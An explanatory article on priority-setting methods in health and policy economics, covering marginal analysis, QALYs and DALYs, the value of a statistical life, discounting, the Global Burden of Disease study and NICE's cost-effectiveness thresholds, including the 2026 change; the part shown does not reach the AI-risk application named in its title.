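# Priority-setting methods in public health, science funding and policy economics, and their use on AI risk

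## What a priority-setting method decides, and the terms it uses

Priority-setting methods are procedures for deciding which problems to spend money on first when there is not enough for all of them. Health services use them to choose treatments, research funders to divide budgets, regulators to compare policies, and emergency planners to sort hazards. Economists have recently begun applying some of these methods to risk from advanced AI.

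An official with $30 million might have to choose among five projects that each cost $10 million and would bring benefits worth $200 million, $120 million, $90 million, $30 million and $8 million. Stokey (2006) used these figures in *Giving Aid Effectively* to explain how economists rank projects under a budget. Dividing each benefit by its cost gives ratios of 20, 12, 9, 3 and 0.8. The last project costs more than it returns, so the official can drop it whatever her budget. The other four are worth doing and would all pass a test that only separates good projects from bad ones. But she can pay for only three, so she has to rank them, and the project that would return three times its cost gets nothing.

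### Opportunity cost and the margin

Suppose she funds the $30 million project anyway, perhaps because it has a persuasive advocate, and leaves out the one worth $90 million. She spends $10 million either way, but she gives up $90 million of benefit. Economists call this the opportunity cost, which is the benefit the money would have produced if spent on the next best option. Sampson, Leech and Garcia-Lorenzo (2023), in *Opportunity costs in health care*, describe a common picture in which health technologies are books on a full shelf and the opportunity cost of a new book is the best one that no longer fits.

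*What are economic costs and when should they be used* points out that the loss from funding a malaria programme can be counted as either the money value of the resources or the health they would have produced in another programme. The second is often more informative but harder to measure, since nobody records which patients would have benefited. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. Some other patients lose out, for example, when NICE recommends a new and more expensive treatment, but *Developing a Value Framework* notes that NICE gives the NHS no guidance on which services to remove, delay or shrink to find the money.

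The best use of the next sum of money depends on its marginal benefit, meaning what that sum would achieve, which may be very different from the average benefit of earlier sums. Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, teaches this difference with an example from a 1975 article by Neuhauser and Lewicki on the stool guaiac test, a cheap test for hidden blood as a sign of colon cancer. In a population of 10,000, 72 people have the cancer, and each test detects 11 out of 12 cancers. One round of testing costs $77,550, including the follow-up of positive results, and finds 66 cases, at $1,175 per case. People who test positive are not tested again, so each further round can find only the few cancers that every earlier round missed.

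After six rounds the programme has found practically all 72 cases for $175,749, an average of $2,441 per case. But each extra case costs $5,492 in the second round, $49,150 in the third and about $47 million in the sixth, because the sixth round costs $12,494 and finds roughly 0.0003 of a case. Someone deciding whether to add a sixth round needs the $47 million figure, which the average obscures by including the cheap detections of the first round. The American Cancer Society was recommending six tests when the article came out, and according to Baker it later recommended fewer.

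Brown and Burrows (1990), in *The sixth stool guaiac test*, disputed the $47 million figure, which depends on a strong assumption. It treats repeat tests as independent, so that a cancer missed by five tests is as likely as any other to be found by the next. That may not be true of real tumours, and other assumptions would change the figure for the sixth round, perhaps by a lot. The point about averages still holds as long as the early rounds find most of the cases.

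The same reasoning applies between programmes. Donaldson and Mitton (2020), in *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown*, ask how a health service should divide money between heart operations and hip replacements. To use invented numbers, suppose heart surgery has so far produced 100 years of healthy life per $1 million and hip surgery 60. Surgeons tend to treat the patients with most to gain first, so if the heart programme has already reached most of those, the next $1 million might produce 20 years there and 40 in hip surgery. The money should then go to hip surgery, even though its average is lower. As money moves, the hip programme reaches patients who gain less, while the heart programme gives up its least valuable operations first. The transfer should stop when the next dollar does equal good in both, which can be worked out without deciding whether hearts matter more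 than hips.

This works best when a planner can move money in small amounts. A hospital or a vaccine factory has to be funded in full or not at all, so the planner has to compare one complete set of purchases with another.

### Common units: QALYs, DALYs and the value of a statistical life

The heart and hip comparison depends on the assumption that both programmes produce the same kind of benefit. Health economists use two main units to make that roughly true.

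One quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that counts as equivalent. Analysts estimate how long a patient will live after a treatment and weight each year by a quality-of-life score between 0 and 1, as NICE's *Glossary* explains. York Health Economics Consortium's *Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY)* (2016) gives the example of someone who lives ten years at a score of 0.8 and then five at 0.5, which comes to (10 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.5) = 10.5 QALYs.

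A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. DALYs measure harm, so a good programme averts them, whereas it gains QALYs. The World Health Organization favours DALYs for comparing health between countries, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)* (2016).

Neither unit helps an official compare a cancer screening programme with a road or a clean-air rule. That comparison requires putting deaths and money on one scale, usually by using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 a year to bear an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in that year, they receive $10 million in total and one extra death is expected among them, so the value of a statistical life is $10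 million. The value can also be calculated from what people would pay for safety. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, which again makes $10 million. The agency notes that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

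The choice of this unit has changed policy decisions. US agencies used to value a prevented death by the lost earnings and medical costs it avoided, which some of them called the "cost of death". In 1982 the Department of Labor proposed a rule on telling workers about hazardous chemicals, and the White House budget office objected that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits on this measure. The government asked the economist Kip Viscusi to settle the dispute, and he replaced the cost of death with his own estimate of the value of a statistical life. By his account in *Pricing Lives*, the estimated benefits rose tenfold and exceeded the costs, and the government approved the rule shortly afterwards.

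Official values still vary widely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Viscusi reports a value of $2.4 million in 2015 dollars for British transport policy, compared with $9.4 million for the US department at about the same time. Richer people pay more for safety, but he thinks income explains only part of this gap, and he would put the British value at $7.3 million.

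Most of the American evidence comes from wages. Economists compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs, try to hold everything else about the workers and the jobs constant, and estimate the extra pay per unit of risk. The results vary widely. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, report 68 best estimates with a median of about $10 million, a 5th percentile of $1.2 million and a 95th percentile of $26 million. In a larger set of 1,025 estimates, the 5th percentile is below zero, which would mean that the more dangerous jobs paid less.

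*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post that draws on the economist Peter Dorman, denies that there is any evidence of workers demanding higher pay for deadlier jobs. Kniesner and Viscusi think the better recent data do show this, and they answer doubts about whether workers know their risks by saying that workers' beliefs track measured injury rates fairly closely. They also cite studies from outside the labour market, which avoid some of the difficulties with wages. One, on speed limits, gave $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, and another, on the price of cars with air bags, gave $10.5 million in 2015 dollars. Inflation explains little of the difference. The arithmetic is sound regardless of the wage data, but the number used in it could plausibly be several times too high or too low.

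### Discounting

Costs and benefits also arrive at different times. Economists count a sum due later as worth less than the same sum now, chiefly because money in hand can earn a return. Resources' *Discounting the Future* gives the example of Manhattan, which Dutch explorers bought for $24 in 1626. At a little over 6% a year, that $24 would have grown to more than $40 billion by 1990. Discounting reverses this calculation to find what a future sum is worth today.

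*Should I care about my grandchildren's future?* gives the formula for present value as PV = b / (1 + r)^t, where b is the future benefit, r the discount rate and t the number of years to wait. At a rate of 3%, $100 due in 50 years is worth about $23 today, because (1.03)^50 is about 4.4. At 7%, it is worth about $3.40, because (1.07)^50 is about 29.5. The same benefit is therefore worth nearly seven times as much at the lower rate.

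The discount rate matters much less over short periods. Stokey considers a project that costs $100 and returns $100 in each of the next five years. Its benefit-cost ratio is 5 with no discounting, 4.7 at 2% and 4.3 at 5%, so it is worth funding at all three rates. If the same benefits arrive a century later, the ratio is still 5 with no discounting, but it falls to about 0.65 at 2% and 0.03 at 5%, so the project fails at both positive rates. (These two ratios are calculated from the formula; Stokey's printed figures, 0.62 and 0.025, are slightly lower.)

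Analysts who put a money value on lives usually also discount lives saved in the future. The Mercatus Center gives the example of a project that would save 100 lives in 30 years' time. It uses a discount rate of 5%, a blend of the 3% and 7% rates that the US budget office has recommended. At $20 million each, the lives are worth $2 billion in that year but $463 million today, so saving 100 lives then counts for about as much as saving 23 now. Many people find this hard to accept, and when a problem's damage lies far in the future, discounting can determine its priority before anyone has examined the problem itself.

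### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Much confusion about priorities comes from treating three questions as one: how large a problem is, how much a given measure would reduce it, and what to fund next.

The cancer test shows how these differ. The size of the problem is 72 cancers in 10,000 people, and the effect of the measure is that one round of testing finds 66 of them. To decide whether to buy a second round, or a sixth, or to spend the money on kidney dialysis instead, the health service also needs to know what the next round costs, what it has already bought, and what else the money could do.

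A very large problem may therefore deserve little of the next budget if nobody has an affordable way to reduce it. In 2004 the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which eight economists ranked proposals for spending $50 billion on global problems, put measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions at the bottom. According to Stokey, a panel member, the economists agreed that the world should not ignore climate change, but they judged drastic cuts within a few years far too costly for benefits a century or more away, and most of them discounted at 5%. One can dispute that judgement, especially the discount rate, and still agree that the problem is large. It is also a mistake to keep funding a measure just because it has worked well. It may have worked so well that little remains for it to do, or other funders may already be paying for all of it that anyone can use.

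### The methods

Working methods differ in which of these questions they address. Burden studies and risk registers mostly estimate how large problems are, though registers also include how likely they are to happen. Treatment appraisal and benefit-cost analysis assess whether a particular measure's effect justifies its cost. Package design, panel rankings and research budgeting are meant to determine what to fund next.

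They also differ in their units. According to Baker, cost-effectiveness analysis measures the benefit in its own unit, such as years of life, and compares the costs of different ways to obtain it, while benefit-cost analysis converts the benefit into money too. Britain uses both. NICE uses QALYs to inform its recommendations, of which it has made more than 1,500 since March 2000, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science. The rest of the public sector mostly uses benefit-cost analysis, according to a UK government analysis.

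| Method | Who uses it | What it compares | Unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of disease | World Health Organization, health ministries | Diseases, injuries and their causes | DALYs | A ranking by size of harm |
| Treatment appraisal | NICE and similar agencies | A new treatment and current practice | Extra cost per QALY gained | A threshold verdict: fund or refuse |
| Health-package design | Health ministries and their advisers | Services that compete for public money | Cost per DALY averted | A package of services |
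| Benefit-cost analysis | Regulators, finance and transport ministries | The benefits and costs of a policy | Money | A ratio |
| Expert-panel ranking | Copenhagen Consensus | Proposals on unrelated problems | Benefit-cost ratios, plus judgement | A ranking of proposals |
| Research budgeting | Public and charitable research funders | Diseases or fields of study | Money, set against burden and scientific promise | A budget split |
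| National risk register | Government emergency planners | Accidents, natural hazards and attacks | Likelihood and impact | A matrix |

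## Measuring how much harm each disease causes

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) measures the harm from every major disease and injury in one unit, the DALY. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington runs the study. According to *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition*, its first results, in 1993, covered 107 categories of disease in eight regions of the world. By the 2019 round, it estimated deaths from 286 causes in 204 countries and territories. The newest round, GBD 2023, appeared in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025).

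### From deaths and illness to DALYs

The researchers first assign each death to exactly one cause, so that the deaths from all causes add up to the number of people who died. If a man with diabetes dies of a stroke, specialists in both diseases might count his death as theirs, but the researchers count it only once. Some death certificates list only a late complication, such as heart failure, and the researchers divide those deaths among the diseases that probably led to them.

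*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* calculates years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the remaining life expectancy at that age in a reference table. It uses the same table for every country, so a death at 40 counts equally in Japan and Chad.

For illness, researchers estimate how many people are living with each consequence of a disease and multiply that number by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. This gives the years lived with disability. Adding the years of life lost to early death gives the total in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

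Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people, each 30 years early. It causes 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 DALYs. Another condition kills nobody, but 200,000 people live with it for a year, and its disability weight is 0.15. It also causes 200,000 × 0.15 = 30,000 DALYs, so the two rank equally. If the weight were 0.05, the second condition would cause 10,000 DALYs, a third as many as the first.

Many people have several conditions at once. Adding the weights would overstate their loss, and could rate someone with five serious illnesses as worse off than dead. The researchers instead multiply the shares of health that each condition leaves. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the person keeps 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of full health and loses 0.44, rather than the 0.5 that adding would give. The researchers then divide the 0.44 between the two conditions in proportion to their weights.

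Every input is uncertain, so the researchers repeat the calculation 250 times, each time drawing a value for every input from its plausible range. They report the average and a 95% uncertainty interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of results.

### Where disability weights come from

In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set the weights. For the 2010 round, Joshua Salomon and colleagues asked the public instead, through household surveys in five countries and an online survey open to anyone. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different health problems and chose the healthier one. The more respondents agree on a choice, the further apart the two conditions probably are in severity. A statistical model uses thousands of these choices to place the conditions on a single scale of severity.

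The choices place conditions relative to each other but not relative to death. Salomon's team therefore asked some respondents to compare a health programme that saves 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness with one that saves a larger number from a lifelong condition. Someone who thinks preventing 5,000 cases of the condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths implicitly gives it a weight of 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2.

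The surveys agreed well, though less so in Bangladesh. This agreement is some evidence that people in different societies rank illnesses in similar ways. But respondents could judge an illness only by the description they were given. In the 2010 round, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. After the researchers rewrote the description for the 2013 round, the weight rose more than sixfold, to 0.215. A planner comparing deafness with a fatal disease would therefore have reached quite different answers in the two rounds.

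### Dropping age weights and discounting

The original DALY also gave more weight to a year lived in young adulthood than to one in infancy or old age, on the grounds that young adults support other people. It discounted future years at 3% annually, using the method described in the previous section. Critics objected particularly to the age weights, which made some people's health worth less because of their age.

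The 2010 team dropped both adjustments because they wanted the DALY to measure lost health and users of the figures to judge the social value of that health. This raised the relative importance of deaths in childhood. At a 3% discount rate, a death 30 years early counts as about 20 lost years, and a newborn's death, which is 86 years early under the 2010 reference table, counts as about 31. The newborn's death therefore counts roughly one and a half times as much as the other. Without discounting, it counts nearly three times as much.

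Users can restore the discounting, and economists who compare health programmes with other spending often do. DALYs calculated before and after the change are not comparable unless someone recalculates them.

### Estimating what nobody counted

Many countries do not record most causes of death, and few have good surveys of conditions such as depression or back pain. The researchers fill the gaps with statistical models, so they can still publish a figure for every cause, country and year.

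Researchers first adjust the data they have. If one survey defines diabetes more broadly than another, they estimate the usual difference from places where both definitions were used for the same age, sex and year. They correct hospital records for repeat admissions and for patients who never reach a hospital. The models then estimate missing values from other years, similar places and related facts about the country. They can therefore produce an estimate of diabetes burden, with an uncertainty interval, for a country that has no diabetes surveys.

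Estimating missing data with a model is better than treating it as zero, which would make the worst-recorded diseases look harmless. But a national figure may then be mostly a prediction. A minister who wants to know whether a new programme has reduced a disease needs local measurements, because a model with no local data might not show the change at all.

New data can change the estimates substantially. According to reporter.gr's *Έρευνα*, the latest estimates of deaths from childbirth, road injuries and meningitis among women aged 15 to 29 in sub-Saharan Africa were 61% above earlier ones. Each round of estimates also replaces the whole series back to 1990. Anyone studying a trend has to take all the years from one round, because otherwise a change in method can be mistaken for a change in health.

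WHO (2026) released its own estimates in October 2026. The two sets give similar life expectancies for 2023. *Public health round-up* gives WHO's figure as 73.3 years, and news.at's *Menschen werden älter, sind dabei aber länger krank* gives GBD's as 73.8. This agreement is a fairly weak test of the estimates because it does not show that deaths were divided correctly among causes or that illness was measured well.

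### What the 2023 round found

The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023 (interval 2.57 to 3.08 billion), 6.1% more than in 2010. But after adjusting for population growth and aging, the DALY rate fell by 12.6% (11.0 to 14.1). The adjusted rate rose for some conditions, including anxiety disorders, for which it rose by 62.8% (34.0 to 107.5).

The table gives the five largest causes, followed by three smaller ones that show how the ranking behaves.

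| Cause | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | 95% interval | Rank in 1990 | Rank in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 193 | 176–209 | 5 | 1 |
| Neonatal disorders | 170 | 159–183 | 1 | 2 |
| Stroke | 157 | 141–172 | 4 | 3 |
| Lower respiratory infections | 98.7 | 87.7–112 | 3 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 75.2–107 | 20 | 5 |
| Low back pain | 70.4 | 49.7–95.1 | 13 | 9 |
| Malaria | 51.6 | 21.4–94.4 | 10 | 15 |
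| Measles | 12.5 | 5.1–22.2 | 6 | 55 |

Heart disease clearly causes more harm than diabetes on these figures, but the order further down the ranking is much less certain. With the other estimates unchanged, malaria would rank fifth if its true burden were at the top of its interval, and would drop out of the top 25 if it were at the bottom.

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* gives 1.81 billion years of life lost (interval 1.78 to 1.84 billion) and 990 million years lived with disability (interval 756 million to 1.28 billion). The entire burden of low back pain is years lived with disability. It ranks above malaria because very many people have it and survey respondents gave it a substantial disability weight.

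The gap between how long people live and how long they live in good health has also widened, from 8.7 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, according to news.at's report on *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026). As deaths make up less of the total harm, disease rankings depend more on disability weights, which are among the weaker parts of these rankings.

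### Attributing burden to causes such as smoking

A health ministry might want to know how much harm smoking causes, even though death certificates don't list it as a disease. The GBD researchers estimate smoking's share of the burden using comparative risk assessment. They combine four things: how many people are exposed and how heavily, how much the exposure raises the risk of each disease, the level of exposure that would do least harm (zero for smoking), and the burden of those diseases.

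To use invented numbers, suppose 20 people in every 100 smoke and smokers are six times as likely as others to get a certain disease. If a non-smoker's risk is 1 unit, the population's total risk is (80 × 1) + (20 × 6) = 200 units. If nobody smoked it would be 100. Half of the disease is therefore attributable to smoking, and if it causes 10 million DALYs, smoking receives 5 million of them. The general formula for this share, when people are either exposed or not, is

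p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)),

where p is the proportion exposed and RR is the exposed group's risk divided by everyone else's. The researchers do this for each disease linked to smoking and add up the results. They use measured levels of exposure rather than a simple division into smokers and non-smokers.

In 2023 smoking accounted for 5.8% of all DALYs (4.8 to 7.1), or roughly 160 million. High blood pressure accounted for 8.4% (6.9 to 10.0) and fine-particle air pollution for 8.2% (6.7 to 9.7). The smoking interval is narrower partly because the researchers did not widen it to reflect disagreement between studies, as they do for most risk factors. They made this exception after concerns about how such wide intervals would be interpreted in policy, so the smoking interval is not quite comparable with the others.

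These shares also overlap. Salt raises blood pressure, which causes heart disease, so the same lost year can count under both diet and blood pressure. In 2023 behavioural risks accounted for 808 million DALYs, metabolic risks for 507 million, and environmental and occupational risks for 445 million. These add up to 1.76 billion, but all risk factors together accounted for only 1.27 billion (1.18 to 1.38).

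An attributable share for smoking compares the present world with one in which nobody had smoked, so it doesn't predict what an anti-smoking campaign would achieve. A campaign persuades only some smokers to stop, and those who stop keep part of the extra risk for years. To judge the campaign, an official needs to know how many people it will persuade and what it will cost.

### The dispute over burden as a guide to spending

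The health economist Alan Williams made a broader version of this objection in 1999. He argued that the total burden of a disease does not show how much an action would improve health or what it would cost. If the official already knows the costs and effects of every available programme, knowing the total helps little in choosing between them, and Williams thought the effort of measuring it would be better used to evaluate treatments.

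Suppose one disease causes 10 million DALYs a year, and the best programme against it would avert 10,000 of them for $100 million. Another disease causes 1 million DALYs a year, and the best programme against it would avert 500,000 for the same money. Averting a DALY costs $10,000 for the first disease and $200 for the second, so the money should go to the second, even though the first causes ten times as many DALYs.

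Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who had led the original study, replied that they had never proposed allocating money by burden alone. They saw burden estimates as one input, to use alongside evidence on cost-effectiveness. Measuring the burden of all diseases consistently can reveal problems that attract little attention because they rarely kill, such as depression. It also produces figures on deaths and prevalence that analysts need to estimate a treatment's effect on a whole population.

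I think Williams was right about the spending decision itself. A burden ranking can badly mislead someone who reads it as a list of what to fund. Measles, for example, fell from 6th place in 1990 to 55th in 2023, largely because of vaccination. If a government cut vaccination because measles now ranks so low, the disease would soon return.

The reply is stronger where nobody yet has good evidence on treatments. A large burden can then be a reason to research them, though comparing research budgets with burden has its own difficulties. The size of the burden also limits how much money a programme can use. In the example above, a third $100 million spent on the smaller disease might avert almost no further harm.

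On its own, GBD 2023 can only show where to look for the most effective policies and interventions. Enthusiasm for the study can obscure this limit, as when its collaborators write that it can "help identify the specific policies and targeted interventions that will be most impactful".

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Burden estimates record harm that has already occurred. This hardly matters for heart disease, because next year's toll will be close to this year's. But a disaster that comes once in several decades barely appears in the figures until it happens.

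When the 2019 round appeared in October 2020, COVID-19 had already killed more than a million people, but the estimates stopped at 2019 and so included no burden from the disease. In the next round, Ferrari, Santomauro and colleagues ranked COVID-19 as the largest single cause of DALYs in 2021, at about 212 million, ahead of heart disease (*Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, 2024). GBD 2023 has since replaced those estimates. By 2023, COVID-19 was no longer among the leading causes, and the burden of the wider group of infectious, maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions had returned to its pre-pandemic level.

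Unlike this burden, the danger of a new pandemic was already present in 2019 and did not largely disappear between 2021 and 2023. An official who budgeted by burden would have spent nothing on preparation when it could have helped most, spent a great deal during the emergency, and then cut the programme. The same problem arises with violence. The Rwandan genocide appears in the study as a jump in the burden of injuries in 1994, and nobody could have predicted it from the figures for earlier years.

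Averaging over a longer period helps in some cases. If a pandemic that caused 200 million DALYs struck once every 50 years, the average loss would be 4 million DALYs a year, even though most annual reports would show none. Hazards such as floods recur often enough to leave a good record, so an average of past losses may be a reasonable guide. The record for pandemics is short and the worst ones are rare, so to estimate an expected loss, analysts have to model outbreaks that have not happened. A kind of disaster that has never happened has no past losses to average.

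Comparative risk assessment does not solve this problem, because it only divides up burden that already exists. Researchers can attribute lung cancer to smoking because people have smoked and developed the disease. But an epidemic that poor laboratory safety might cause in ten years has not yet caused any DALYs, so the share attributed to poor laboratory safety is zero, however dangerous it is.

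## Judging a treatment against a cost-effectiveness threshold

Health services decide whether to buy a particular new drug using health technology assessment, which compares a treatment's extra benefit with its extra cost. They cannot make this decision from a burden ranking. NICE does this work in England, and the NHS must by law fund the treatments it recommends, normally within three months (Department of Health and Social Care, *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations*, 2025). NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year (NICE, 2025).

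### From scope to verdict

An appraisal starts with a scope, which defines the patients, the treatment and the comparator, the standard NHS care that the treatment would replace. The choice of comparator can determine the result, because a drug that adds two years of life compared with no treatment might add only two months compared with a cheap drug that patients already take.

The company then submits its evidence, and an independent group reviews it. Clinical trials usually follow patients for much less than a lifetime, so analysts build a model to project the remaining years. Much of a drug's estimated benefit may fall in years that no trial covered. *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health* (Naci, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models combine trials with observational studies and data on service use.

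NICE prefers to measure quality of life with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula called a value set, based on the public's judgements of different health states, converts the answers into a score. NICE's *The reference case* sets the discount rate for both costs and QALYs at 3.5% a year.

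Suppose the model gives these results for a new lung drug. The figures are invented and leave out discounting.

| | Years of life | Quality score | QALYs | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | 4 | 0.6 | 2.40 | £12,000 |
| New drug | 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.15 | £36,000 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | £24,000 |

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost divided by the extra health, so £24,000 / 0.75 = £32,000 per QALY. Dividing the drug's whole cost by all 3.15 QALYs would give about £11,400, but that counts health that patients would have had anyway. The gain of 0.75 QALYs per patient in this example is larger than the median of 0.49 that Naci and colleagues found across 339 appraisals.

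The ratio also depends on the treatment's price, which the company can change. If NICE will pay at most £30,000 per QALY, the extra cost can be no more than 0.75 × £30,000 = £22,500, so the company has to cut the price by £1,500. Companies often offer such discounts in confidence, so outsiders may never learn the final ratio.

An independent committee decides which version of the model to accept, after hearing from patients, carers and clinicians. Until April 2026 it used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions*, the committee had to consider other factors explicitly once a ratio passed £20,000, and it needed an increasingly strong case above £30,000. At £32,000, the lung drug would have struggled but could still have been approved. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers*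 cites an estimate that rejection became more likely than approval only at about £40,000.

### Two bases for a threshold

A ratio of £32,000 per QALY can be judged only against a limit. One way to set the limit is to use the opportunity cost, which under a fixed budget is the health that other patients lose. Suppose the NHS gains one QALY for every £13,000 it spends on existing services. For each QALY the lung drug provides, other patients then lose about two and a half, and any threshold above £13,000 lowers the nation's total health.

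The other way is to ask what people would pay for better health, much as the value of a statistical life reflects what they would pay for safety. *International lessons in new methods for grading and integrating cost effectiveness evidence* traces this approach to welfare economics, in which an exchange is worthwhile if the buyer values the good more than its opportunity cost.

The value people place on a QALY can be very different from what a health system spends to produce one. If people value a QALY at £60,000 and the NHS can produce one for £13,000, they have a good reason to give the NHS a bigger budget. That doesn't justify paying £60,000 per QALY for a drug out of the present budget, because the same money would give other patients more than four QALYs. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* makes this objection to several common limits, including $50,000 per QALY in the United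 States and the World Health Organization's former rule of thumb of one to three times a country's GDP per person.

NICE began work in 1999 with no explicit threshold. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 because that matched the pattern of its committees' past decisions, not because it had derived the range from either basis. The Department of Health and Social Care describes the range as a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access.

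### Estimating what the NHS gives up

Economists at the University of York later tried to measure the opportunity cost directly. *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (Claxton, Martin and colleagues, 2015) used spending records from 152 primary care trusts, the local bodies that then bought most of England's health care. The records divided each trust's spending into 23 disease groups. The researchers estimated how a change in a trust's total budget affected its spending on each group, and how that spending affected mortality.

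Comparing trusts directly would mislead, because the NHS sends more money to areas with more illness. In later data, Martin, Claxton and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health*, found that higher spending went with higher mortality until they adjusted for need. Both studies therefore looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that changes an area's spending but has no other effect on its deaths. The 2015 study used socioeconomic data, while the 2023 study used features of the funding formula. When the government revises that formula, it moves each area towards its new target over several years, so two areas with similar needs can have different budgets for a while. The difference in their death rates is then better evidence of how spending affects mortality.

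Claxton's team could estimate how spending affected deaths in only 11 of the 23 disease groups. They converted those deaths into lost years of life, then assumed that spending reduces the burden of illness in the same proportion as it reduces lost years. For the other 12 groups, which include mental health, they assumed the average effect from the first 11. The result was £12,936 per QALY for 2008 spending. They estimated an 89% probability that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97% probability that it was below £30,000.

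They applied this figure to ranibizumab, a drug for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling in the eye that can damage sight. Before its maker agreed a discount scheme, the drug would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year. At £12,936 per QALY, spending that much would have displaced 6,184 QALYs and led to 411 more deaths, mostly from circulatory, respiratory and gastrointestinal diseases and cancer. About four-fifths of the lost QALYs (4,987) came from worse quality of life during illness. The team had no direct data on how spending changes quality of life, so this part of the estimate depends on the assumed link between deaths and quality of life.

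In *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, Zamora and Towse (2023) criticise these assumptions. The 89% and 97% probabilities account for statistical error in the effects on deaths, but not for uncertainty in the later steps. Claxton's team also scaled up their separate estimates for each disease group by 38%, because the estimates did not account for the whole of a change in spending. Without that adjustment the result is £18,317. Zamora and Towse find several other plausible sets of assumptions that put the figure between £20,000 and £30,000. Towse works at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), which receives money from the drug industry's trade association, but readers can see the assumptions in the York study itself, and the objection to its stated certainty is sound.

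Claxton and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that £12,936 was more likely to be too high than too low, because other reasonable assumptions would, on balance, lower it. Their method leaves out the benefits of preventing disease, for example, and counts health effects only for people at risk in a single year. They also found that spending has larger effects in trusts under financial pressure, which are the most likely to cut services to pay for a new drug.

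Later estimates are mostly lower. Martin and colleagues estimate that a QALY cost about £6,000 to £7,000 across all NHS spending in 2016/17, and about £8,000 for locally purchased services. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because overlapping groups of researchers produced the estimates using the same conversion from deaths to QALYs. The health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its own assessments.

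How much these disagreements matter depends on the decision. Suppose NICE approves a drug that provides 1,000 QALYs and costs the NHS £30 million, or £30,000 per QALY.

| Cost of a QALY from existing care | QALYs displaced by £30 million | Net effect on health |
|---|---|---|
| £7,000 | about 4,300 | loss of 3,300 |
| £13,000 | about 2,300 | loss of 1,300 |
| £20,000 | 1,500 | loss of 500 |
| £30,000 | 1,000 | none |

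The drug breaks even only at the top of the range that Zamora and Towse consider plausible. The dispute is mainly about how large the loss is for drugs priced near the old upper limit, but for cheaper drugs it can be about whether there is a loss.

Naci and colleagues did a similar calculation for 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. These drugs cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion and gave patients 3.75 million QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, existing services could have produced 5 million QALYs with that money, so the drugs caused a net loss of 1.25 million. But the drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so if existing care costs £25,000 per QALY, the same data imply a net gain of about 750,000.

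Their calculation also uses each drug's price at appraisal, although prices tend to fall when patents expire. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers* gives a numerical example that includes those later years. In it, a drug lowers total health only if the NHS pays more than £50,000 per QALY during the patent. The example covers only one invented drug, but it shows that approving an expensive drug can still increase total health if patients go on using it long after it becomes cheap.

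### The higher threshold of April 2026

In April 2026, on the government's instructions, NICE raised its cost-effectiveness threshold for new medicines to a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The increase was part of a trade deal announced the previous December. The United States agreed not to impose tariffs on British medicines for three years. In return, Britain agreed to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% over a decade (Cooban, 2026, *UK-US pharma deal could lead to nearly 230,000 unnecessary deaths in England*).

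At the time of the deal, only NICE's board could change the threshold, so the government amended the regulations. From 24 March 2026, ministers could direct NICE on the threshold, but not on whether to recommend a particular treatment (UK government, 2026). The government argued that elected ministers should decide how much of the health budget goes to new medicines. It went ahead after a consultation in which 40% of those who explained their answer to the first question feared political interference, and 76% of all respondents opposed ending NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a direction (Department of Health and Social Care, *Changes to NICE regulations*, 2026).

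The government's argument is reasonable if the threshold expresses what the public will pay for health. But ministers cannot choose how much health the NHS loses when it moves money to new drugs. The department did not estimate that loss in its impact assessment, on the grounds that the new power would have no effect until ministers used it.

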